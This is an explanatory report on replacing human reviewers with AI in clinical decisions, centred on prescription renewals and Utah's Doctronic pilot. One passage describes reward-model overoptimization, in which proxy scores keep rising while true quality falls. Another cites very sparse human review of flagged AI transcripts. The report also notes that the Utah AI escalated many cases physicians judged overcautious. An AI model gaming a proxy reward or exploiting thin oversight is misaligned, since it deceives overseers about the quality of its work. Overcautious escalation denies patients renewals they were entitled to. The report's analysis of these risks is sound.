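The rates probably overstate the danger to patients. The grading software often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might handle without advice. The researchers warn against treating the rates as the frequency of real injuries. They also chose the weights because the ranking of the systems stayed stable when the weights changed slightly, so 24 isn't an estimate of how much worse a severe injury is than a mild one. But NOHARM isn't the only evidence of a problem. A separate evaluation by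 physicians, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), found that 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe.

NOHARM itself uses language models as reviewers to grade the answers. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78), which supports using it to compare systems.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 American physicians write plans for some of the cases, with and without AI. Physicians did better when they had access to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, but many left out good suggestions it had made. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's. So people and current language models also seem to make different mistakes. However, NOHARM's scoring favours combining plans, because most of the severe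 errors were omissions and a combined plan leaves out less.

Other tests show how hard it is to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Cortico tested 11 language models on 250 simulated patients. GPT-5.2 was the safest by the company's measure and missed five of 156 urgent cases, but it escalated 71% of the routine ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview most often included the right diagnosis in its first three suggestions but had the lowest safety score. Cortico announced these results in a press release for its own benchmark, so they need independent confirmation.

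A model can also have high rates of both missed emergencies and false alarms. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, on 60 cases written by clinicians, which they varied to make nearly 1,000. Tangermann reports in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* that it failed to send the patient to hospital in more than half of the emergencies, and sent 64% of those who didn't need immediate care to the emergency room. OpenAI replied that the study misinterpreted how people use the service and that the company continues to improve its models.

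### When applicants learn what the model approves

Testing a model on old requests shows how it will do on new ones only if the two are similar, but people change their requests once they learn what the model approves. Some changes are useful. If the model stops requests without a recent blood test, doctors may order more blood tests. Other changes only make a bad request look good, as when a doctor leaves out that the patient drinks heavily. Both kinds of change raise the approval rate, so the clinic can't tell from that rate whether the requests have improved.

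Even random rewording can get bad requests through. The clinic's model approves 20% of bad requests. If each attempt had a separate 20% chance, the chance of approval within five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. False approvals would rise from ten to about 34 if all 50 patients tried up to five times. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that stops a request once will often stop a similar one. But applicants can learn from each refusal, which would improve their chances.

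Some evidence suggests that wording matters this much. In the NOHARM study, specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse on the altered cases. In the test of ChatGPT Health, it was almost 12 times as likely to play down symptoms after the patient or a friend said the symptoms weren't serious. A patient who wants a renewal could easily add such a sentence.

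Pharmacists can be fooled too, but they might remember a patient's earlier attempts, and a story that persuades one pharmacist may not persuade another. If many clinics use the same model, a wording that works at one will probably work at the others, and people can share or sell it.

AI researchers have studied a more extreme version of this problem. To train a chatbot, developers often build a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) tested what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Measuring human preferences directly would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the imitations.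 As the optimisation continued, true quality rose and then fell.

For chatbots trained this way, the curve roughly follows the formula

R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in true quality and d measures how far training has moved the chatbot's answers from the original ones (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. The gain is greatest when ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, falls to zero when d is about 7.4, and is −1.5 when d is 10. Beyond the peak, the imitation's scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, so a developer who sees only those scores would think that training was still working.

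*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. It also notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. A developer therefore can't use their formula to work out how many more human decisions would make a reviewer model safe to optimise against.

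A patient who rewrites a request twice applies far less pressure than these experiments did, and may only be adding information the clinic needed. A company that used AI to write renewal requests and tested thousands of versions on a copy of the clinic's model would come much closer to the experiments. The clinic could make this harder by limiting resubmissions and sending repeated requests to the pharmacist, but neither step would stop a company that did its testing on its own copy and submitted only the version that passed.

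## Whether oversight works after the reviewer has been replaced

The clinic can correct its model's unusual errors, or respond to applicants who have learned what it approves, only if somebody notices. People usually check all of a new model's decisions, then fewer as the organisation comes to trust it.

### From full review to spot checks

At first, a pharmacist reviews every decision before it takes effect. If the model does well, its decisions then take effect immediately and the pharmacist reviews them all afterwards. Eventually the pharmacist reviews only a sample. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing reduce physicians' review in roughly this order.

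Suppose the model wrongly approves ten of 1,000 requests, and the pharmacist spends three minutes on each file they read and notices 80% of the errors in those files. Any review after the decision happens a few days later, when half the patients have started taking the drug.

| What the pharmacist reviews | Hours of work | False approvals found | Found before the patient takes the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
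| Every decision, before it takes effect | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| Every decision, a few days later | 50 | 8 | 4 |
| A random 10%, a few days later | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Reviewing decisions after they are made, instead of before, saves no work, although patients get their renewals sooner. A later review can still protect a patient whose kidneys would fail over several months, but not one who reacts badly to the first dose. The savings come from switching to spot checks, which directly protect very few patients. Spot checks are mainly useful for finding patterns of errors that the developer can correct for later patients.

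Human checking can fall far below 10%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on AI developers' internal practices, cites Anthropic's reporting that its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. The paper estimates that people review at most about one in a million transcripts overall.

### What spot checks find

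Suppose the clinic now handles 2,000 requests a month, its model makes one dangerous error per 1,000, and a pharmacist checks a random 10%. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one dangerous error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. On average the clinic would wait five and a half months to see a dangerous error, and the model would make about 11 in that time. A year's checks would have a 9% chance of including none of the 24 or so errors.

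The pharmacist also has to recognise the error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes, cites a software vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor had an interest in this result, and some of the extra errors may have been false alarms. But if the clinic's pharmacist noticed only a quarter of the dangerous errors they read, the monthly chance of finding one would fall from 18% to 5%.

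The clinic could find more errors by checking risky requests more often. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 requests are risky because they involve several drugs or a recent change in treatment, and these account for 80% of the dangerous errors. A risky request takes six minutes to check, and any other takes three. The table compares three ways of choosing 200 requests. Its fourth column assumes the model later develops a new blind spot that causes two dangerous errors a month among the requests that seemed safe.

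| Sample | Risky requests checked | Chance of finding a usual error | Chance of finding an error from the new blind spot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 18% | 18% | 12 |
| Mostly risky | 160 | 48% | 5% | 18 |
| Only risky | 200 | 55% | 0% | 20 |

Sampling by risk takes longer and makes it harder to find errors that nobody expected. This matters especially if the clinic uses the model's own score to decide which requests are risky, because that score can indicate high confidence in a wrong prediction.

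The clinic would also have to correct its error count, because the sample would overrepresent risky requests. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, does this by weighting each sampled case by N/n, where N is the number of cases in its group and n is the number sampled. For the clinic, an error in a risky request would count as 400/160 = 2.5 errors, and any other error as 1,600/40 = 40. If a year of checks found eight errors in risky requests and none elsewhere, the clinic would estimate 20 errors. A single error among the other requests would raise the estimate to 60, so the clinic would know little about the group it rarely checked.

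### When reviewers lose practice

Spot checks work only if the pharmacist can still recognise a bad request. The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to mark possible growths. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others.

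The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

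However, the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, no better than before they had it. Either the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas themselves, with or without the software, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer risk, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

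Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so it can't show whether they were hurrying. She also notes that the detection rates were below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply in the United States.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

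| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice in the meantime, which could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish study may have detected a temporary effect. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

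In both studies, doctors continued to perform every examination. The clinic's pharmacist would go from deciding 2,000 requests a month to checking 200, so these studies probably understate the loss of practice. Trainees may be affected more. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for junior doctors who rely on AI so early that they never learn to reason without it. The evidence for this is thin, and *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for colonoscopy. Doctors who had trained with AI did better later, though the study had only six doctors. A clinic that no longer lets junior pharmacists decide ordinary requests would need another way to teach them to recognize a bad request.

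### When the model shapes its own training data

Developers often retrain a model on recent decisions, and after automation most of those decisions are the model's own. Suppose the model approves a dangerous drug combination that pharmacists would always have refused, and the clinic receives 500 requests for it in a year. Pharmacists spot-check 50 of these approvals, but because of automation bias they overturn only half. The clinic's records then contain 475 approvals and 25 refusals, so a new model trained on them will learn that reviewers approve the combination 95% of the time.

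The same thing can happen when people make every decision with a model's help. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) points out that once a doctor accepts an AI suggestion, the record no longer distinguishes it from the doctor's own entry. The paper proposes tagging these entries with the model's version, its confidence and whether the doctor changed the suggestion. Developers could then track how much of their training data the model had influenced, but the tags wouldn't show what the doctor would have decided alone.

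Training on outcomes avoids copying the model's decisions, but it can repeat the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, because injuries the model prevents never appear in the data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) warns that retraining a model on data collected after a successful launch can remove the signals that made it useful.

Doctors' trust in a model can also hide a drop in its accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who ignored a model, matched their treatment rates to its predictions, or treated almost everyone it rated above 50% and almost no one below. Treatment changes a patient's outcome, so the monitoring depended on which patients went untreated. When accuracy fell mainly for high-risk patients, greater trust considerably delayed the alarm because few of those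 patients went untreated. Trust made little difference when accuracy fell for a wider range of patients.

### When professional standards change

A model can also become wrong because medical guidance changes and the model does not. Suppose a regulator warns that two common drugs are dangerous together. The clinic's archive contains years of approvals for the pair and no refusals, so a model trained on it will keep approving them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) makes this point about drug safety alerts. Staff can rewrite a system based on explicit rules, but retraining a model requires new examples, and there are none right after an alert.

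The clinic has quicker remedies than retraining. It could send every request for the pair to a pharmacist or, if it uses a general-purpose language model, add the warning to the model's instructions. Someone still has to read the alert and work out which requests it affects. Pharmacists who review requests do this as part of their job, but an organisation that has replaced them has to assign it to someone.

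Tests based on past decisions would make the problem worse. If 2% of the clinic's test cases involve the pair and the recorded answers date from before the warning, a model that correctly refuses them all will lose two percentage points of agreement. The clinic would have to correct the old answers before using the test to choose between versions of the model.

### Keeping an independent check

If pharmacists did blinded reviews of 200 randomly chosen requests each month, they would stay in practice and produce training data that the model had not influenced. At three minutes each, the reviews would take ten hours a month.

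*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* illustrates why accuracy should be measured against labels independent of those used to train the model. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays with and without help from a deliberately imperfect model, whose training labels came from the same public collection as the X-rays. Against the collection's labels, the model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Against grades from a blinded panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. When the model and the collection's labels shared a mistake, students were marked correct in the first comparison for accepting it. But the panel called 23 images indeterminate, so the second comparison used only 27 and could easily have missed a real benefit.

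Blinded review still finds few rare errors because it relies on a random sample. The clinic can avoid this problem by mixing seeded cases, which are invented requests with known answers, in with the real ones. If the model normally stops 80% of bad requests, it should stop about 40 of 50 bad seeded requests. If it stopped only 30, the drop would probably not be due to chance, and the clinic would have found it within a month.

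Seeded cases can test the pharmacists too. Suppose staff add 20 false approvals to the spot checks and the pharmacists find 12. If the pharmacists also find three real errors in the same checks, there were probably about five. But this estimate is too optimistic if the invented errors are easier to notice than real ones, and seeding can test only for mistakes someone has thought of. Staff must also make sure that no pharmacy fills an invented prescription.

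An outcome registry, which links each decision to later events such as hospital admissions, can reveal mistakes that nobody thought of, including ones that pharmacists share with the model. A single clinic will have trouble learning from one, though. If 1% of its 2,000 patients go into hospital each month anyway, chance alone will make the number vary between about 11 and 29, so two extra admissions won't stand out. Across 100 such clinics, the usual number would be about 2,000, with a normal range of roughly 1,910 to 2,090. If the model caused two extra admissions at each clinic, the total would rise by 200, and the increase would be clear as long as the usual rate was known and stable.

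### When to stop

Monitoring protects patients only if a bad result leads to action. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes a way to decide which AI outputs a hospital can accept automatically. The paper warns that even if the system passes its tests before launch, errors among the accepted cases still need to be monitored afterwards. It recommends recalibrating the system or returning to human review of every case if errors rise.

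Suppose the clinic returns to full review whenever a month's random sample of 200 contains at least two dangerous errors. At the usual rate of one error per 1,000, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate rose to five per 1,000, the rule would trigger full review in only about 26% of months. The clinic would then wait nearly four months on average, during which the model would make about 38 dangerous errors. Returning to full review after a single error would raise the monthly chance of catching the increase to 63%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 18%.

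The clinic must also be able to carry out its own stopping rule. Reviewing 2,000 requests a month at three minutes each takes 100 hours, and a clinic that has kept only enough pharmacists for ten hours of checking can't do that at short notice. It would have to keep the model running or make patients wait for their medicine. An organisation that wants a credible stopping rule has to give up some of its savings to keep trained reviewers available, or arrange to borrow them.

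### Human decisions only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that an algorithm make the first decision and that a human review a case only if the affected person appeals. They argue that this uses scarce experts where they matter most and gives people a say. An appellant may also supply a fact that the algorithm lacked. In their example, a patient in Hawaii needs a kidney. An algorithm might handle distance from the donor sensibly for most patients, but a human could see that Hawaii's remoteness justifies an exception.

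Cohen and colleagues take several design ideas from American courts. Reviewers could decide some questions afresh and, on others, overturn the algorithm only for a clear error. A central team could handle appeals from many hospitals, which would help it notice biases that can't be seen in any single case. An organisation could discourage weak appeals by charging a fee or choosing which appeals to hear, and could provide free assistance to people with few resources. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that little direct evidence compares such arrangements, and that people may not use a right to appeal.

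*The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming law article described by Bar-Ilan University, gives a reason to expect this in medicine. It argues that AI rules tend to treat patients as independent holders of rights, when many are anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgment. A patient who assumes the clinic had a good reason to stop a renewal won't appeal.

The more serious weakness for safety is that people rarely appeal against approvals, even dangerous ones, because they got what they asked for and don't know that anything is wrong. The clinic's original model made 38 false refusals and ten false approvals per 1,000 requests. If half of the wrongly refused patients appealed and won, 19 errors would disappear. But if a false approval does as much harm as 50 false refusals, and each false refusal counts as one point, the total harm would fall only from 538 points to 519.

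Retraining the model on successful appeals could increase the danger, because the developer would learn only where the model had been too strict, and the model would become more likely to approve requests. To balance this, an organisation would also need a blinded review of approvals.

Appeals work better when people compete for something scarce, as in most of Cohen and colleagues' examples. If an algorithm wrongly gives one patient a kidney, another patient goes without and has a reason to object. Cohen and colleagues would also let doctors, relatives and insurers appeal. At the clinic, the pharmacist who hands over the drug could challenge an approval, but only if they still have the time and information to do so.

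### What regulators require after release

Under guidance that the US FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could let a developer retrain a model regularly, as long as each version passed a set test. But if the test's answers came from old decisions, every version could pass while following an outdated standard.

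Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but this depends on someone suspecting the device. Active monitoring is less common. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and calls for statistical tests that need few human labels.

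*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023) argues that AI needs to be monitored the way new drugs are. It reports no known published discussion of a monitoring protocol for IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system. It suggests this may be because the system is locked, meaning it doesn't change in use. A locked system can still become less accurate if clinics buy new cameras or start screening different patients.

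The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use, and to report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which include these duties. Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum share of decisions that people must check, so the organisation and its supplier largely decide how far to reduce human review.

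### Who is liable when no human decided

If a pharmacist carelessly approves a dangerous renewal, the patient can sue the pharmacist or the employer for negligence. If a model approves the renewal alone, no individual has made the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes accountability as spread across the developers of such systems, the organisations that deploy them and the people who operate them.

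The patient could claim that the clinic was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the model, that the developer sold a defective product, or both. In the United States, courts haven't settled when software counts as a product for this purpose. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI in products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers responsible without proof of carelessness, but the patient must generally still show that the product was defective and caused the injury. One bad approval doesn't prove a defect, since even a good model makes some mistakes.

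The clinic's monitoring records could therefore become important evidence. If its spot checks had found dangerous approvals and it had carried on anyway, it would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably. If it had never checked, there would be no such record, but a patient's lawyer could argue that failing to check was itself careless.

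## Prescribing by AI in Utah, with physician agreement as the test

In January 2026, an AI system began handling requests to renew prescriptions in Utah, the same job the invented clinic gives its model. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers online consultations with an AI and with human doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce called the arrangement the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Physicians check all of the AI's decisions at first and fewer as trust in it grows. So far, the main evidence for trusting it is how often physicians agree with its decisions.

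### What the contract allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the contract that Doctronic and two state agencies signed in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. One of the agencies, the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the rules on who may practise medicine, promised that for 12 months it would take no action against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company keeps to the contract. Patients can still sue. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

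The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The contract lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the office also notes that kidney tests matter for patients on metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

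A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The AI looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.
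4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines, and either approves the renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

The AI must escalate a case if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician before dispensing the drug.

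Physicians' review shrinks in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The contract lists physicians' agreement with the AI as a benchmark but sets no rate Doctronic must reach. It postpones the review of clinical outcomes until the third stage, when physicians check only a sample.

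The state has since lengthened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before moving to the second stage, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, the total rises from 250 to 2,250.

### A 99.2% match in urgent care

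When Doctronic applied to the state, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations held by video or online. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced the company's founders that the AI could safely renew prescriptions. The founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are two of the study's eight authors.

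The AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis in roughly 95 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only four, so in at least 91 cases the plans matched despite different diagnoses. This can easily happen in urgent care, where several minor infections call for rest and the same painkiller. A matching plan is therefore weak evidence that the AI correctly identified the patient's illness.

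Renewing a prescription is also a different task from treating an urgent-care patient. In urgent care, the clinician works out what a new complaint is and how to treat it. For a renewal, the reviewer has to decide whether a drug that was right a year ago is still right, and the patient may feel well. The answer may depend on a slow decline in kidney function that the patient can't feel. In its memo, the state's AI office says a patient's past records are most informative in long-term illness. An AI could match clinicians in all 500 urgent-care cases without ever having to identify a patient who should stop taking a drug.

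### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before accepting the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

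The table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests, although the real sample was small.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The AI and the first physician to review the case agreed about 85% of the time across both kinds of decision. Most of the disagreements were escalations that the physician thought unnecessary, so the AI erred mainly on the side of caution.

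Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gave only a higher figure, 97%, for the recommended renewals and called the results very reasonable. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. The 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate.

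By the table's counts, the second physician sided with the AI on about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals. Nobody rechecked the other 655, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Even deciding by coin toss would have raised it from 91% to about 95.5%. If the second physicians had also read the 655 accepted renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved 622 of the 720, or 86%. In that case, the state could have reported either 97% or 86% agreement from the same reviews, depending on whether it required approval from one physician or both.

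The second reviews are still useful. If a colleague usually finds the first physician's requests for more information unnecessary, some of those requests were probably just caution. Doctronic also used a published scale to rate the risk in cases where the AI and a physician disagreed. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none of these cases rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

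But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and their employer needs a high agreement rate to move to the next stage. They also reviewed renewals that the AI had already recommended, which exposed them to automation bias. A blinded review by outside physicians would be better evidence.

Even outside physicians could miss the same errors as the AI if they saw only the information it had collected. The Doctronic reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given that information. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood-pressure drug last month, the patient forgets to mention it, and the pharmacy records still show the old prescription as active. The AI would recommend renewal, both physicians might agree, and the case would count as a success.

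The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. The slides give no figures, and the comparison depends heavily on how the state measured agreement between physicians. In the disputed renewals, the second physician supported the first in only about a third of cases. Those were the hardest cases, so physicians would probably agree far more often on a random sample. Using the disputed cases as the measure of human agreement would set a very low bar for the AI.

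Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that it knows which escalations physicians found overcautious. This would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment, but the AI would probably also approve some requests that need a physician. The state's office has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

### What a clean first stage would show

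If a group of drugs gets through its 250 prescriptions without a dangerous approval, the true rate of dangerous approvals could still, by the rule of three, be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. An AI that made one dangerous approval per 1,000 would have a 78% chance of passing without one. The state would then learn of its mistakes only after physicians had begun to check less.

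The groups may also be too broad. The cardiovascular class on the original list had about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug, and most would probably be for a few common blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs. The class included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the state has since removed from the list. If flecainide had stayed, it could have moved to the second stage based on the AI's record with cholesterol pills.

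The state didn't find the problem with flecainide by measuring agreement. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards publicly criticised several drugs on the list, and the AI office then proposed new safeguards, including questions about bleeding before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a ban on renewing short courses of steroids without a physician. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before the launch and persuaded the state to remove other drugs, but the criticised drugs had stayed on.

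In its three-month update, the office said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the AI alone, because a physician had to authorise every renewal. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that patients couldn't use the system to get controlled drugs.

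### The dispute over suspending the pilot

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which is mostly physicians, complained that it had learned of the contract only after the system was running. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, and that patients who keep renewing without this reassessment can spend months or years on a drug that no longer suits them.

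The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates as the data came in. Their answer was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the later stages are safe, because those stages remove the physician review that officials relied on.

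The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, wrote to the board in June about the later stages. It said that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed tests of whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Until then, it wanted the board to oppose any move to renewals without a physician. The College has an interest in the outcome, because its members do the work that the AI would take over, but its main point follows from how agreement rates are calculated.

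The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board implies. In its May memo, the AI office describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. If the AI asks every patient about side effects and other medicines, it may do more checking than many patients get now. But this argument also weakens physician agreement as a test, because matching a doctor who barely looked at the file would prove very little.

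A missed renewal can do harm too. The memo cites estimates that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For someone who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure pills, an imperfect AI may be safer than a three-week wait for a doctor. The pilot could show how often this happens, but in its three-month update the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

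### Patients' missing records

Critics also wanted the AI to have each patient's medical record, because pharmacy data show only which drugs the patient collected. A full record could reveal new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a reaction to a single dose. In the May memo, the AI office considered whether to require patients to provide the record or have a free video visit with a clinician, encourage them to do one or the other, or leave the pilot unchanged.

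The office recommended encouraging patients and recording their reasons if they decline. It argued that a strict rule would shut out people with no regular doctor, whom the pilot might help most, and would add only modest protection. In its view, the drug list had already excluded the medicines for which a record matters most.

The office weakened that last argument in the same memo by asking for recent lab results before the AI could keep renewing blood thinners. If those results are necessary, the list still includes drugs for which records matter. Asking for records only for drugs that need them seems a reasonable compromise, since a patient who wants an allergy spray doesn't need a kidney test. But a drug-by-drug rule can't reveal an unexpected fact, such as a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

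### Who answers for a bad renewal

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford whom the state lists as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, discussed the pilot in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it.

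In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and it limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The office now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves.

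Every renewal also goes out under the name of a licensed physician, whom the office describes as accountable for it. But under the contract, the licensing agency won't discipline a Doctronic physician whose only role in a renewal was being its named prescriber. This removes much of the professional accountability that supporters of human decisions want. An injured patient could still sue, but would first have to learn that the renewal caused the injury.

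### Acne, pelvic health and more renewals

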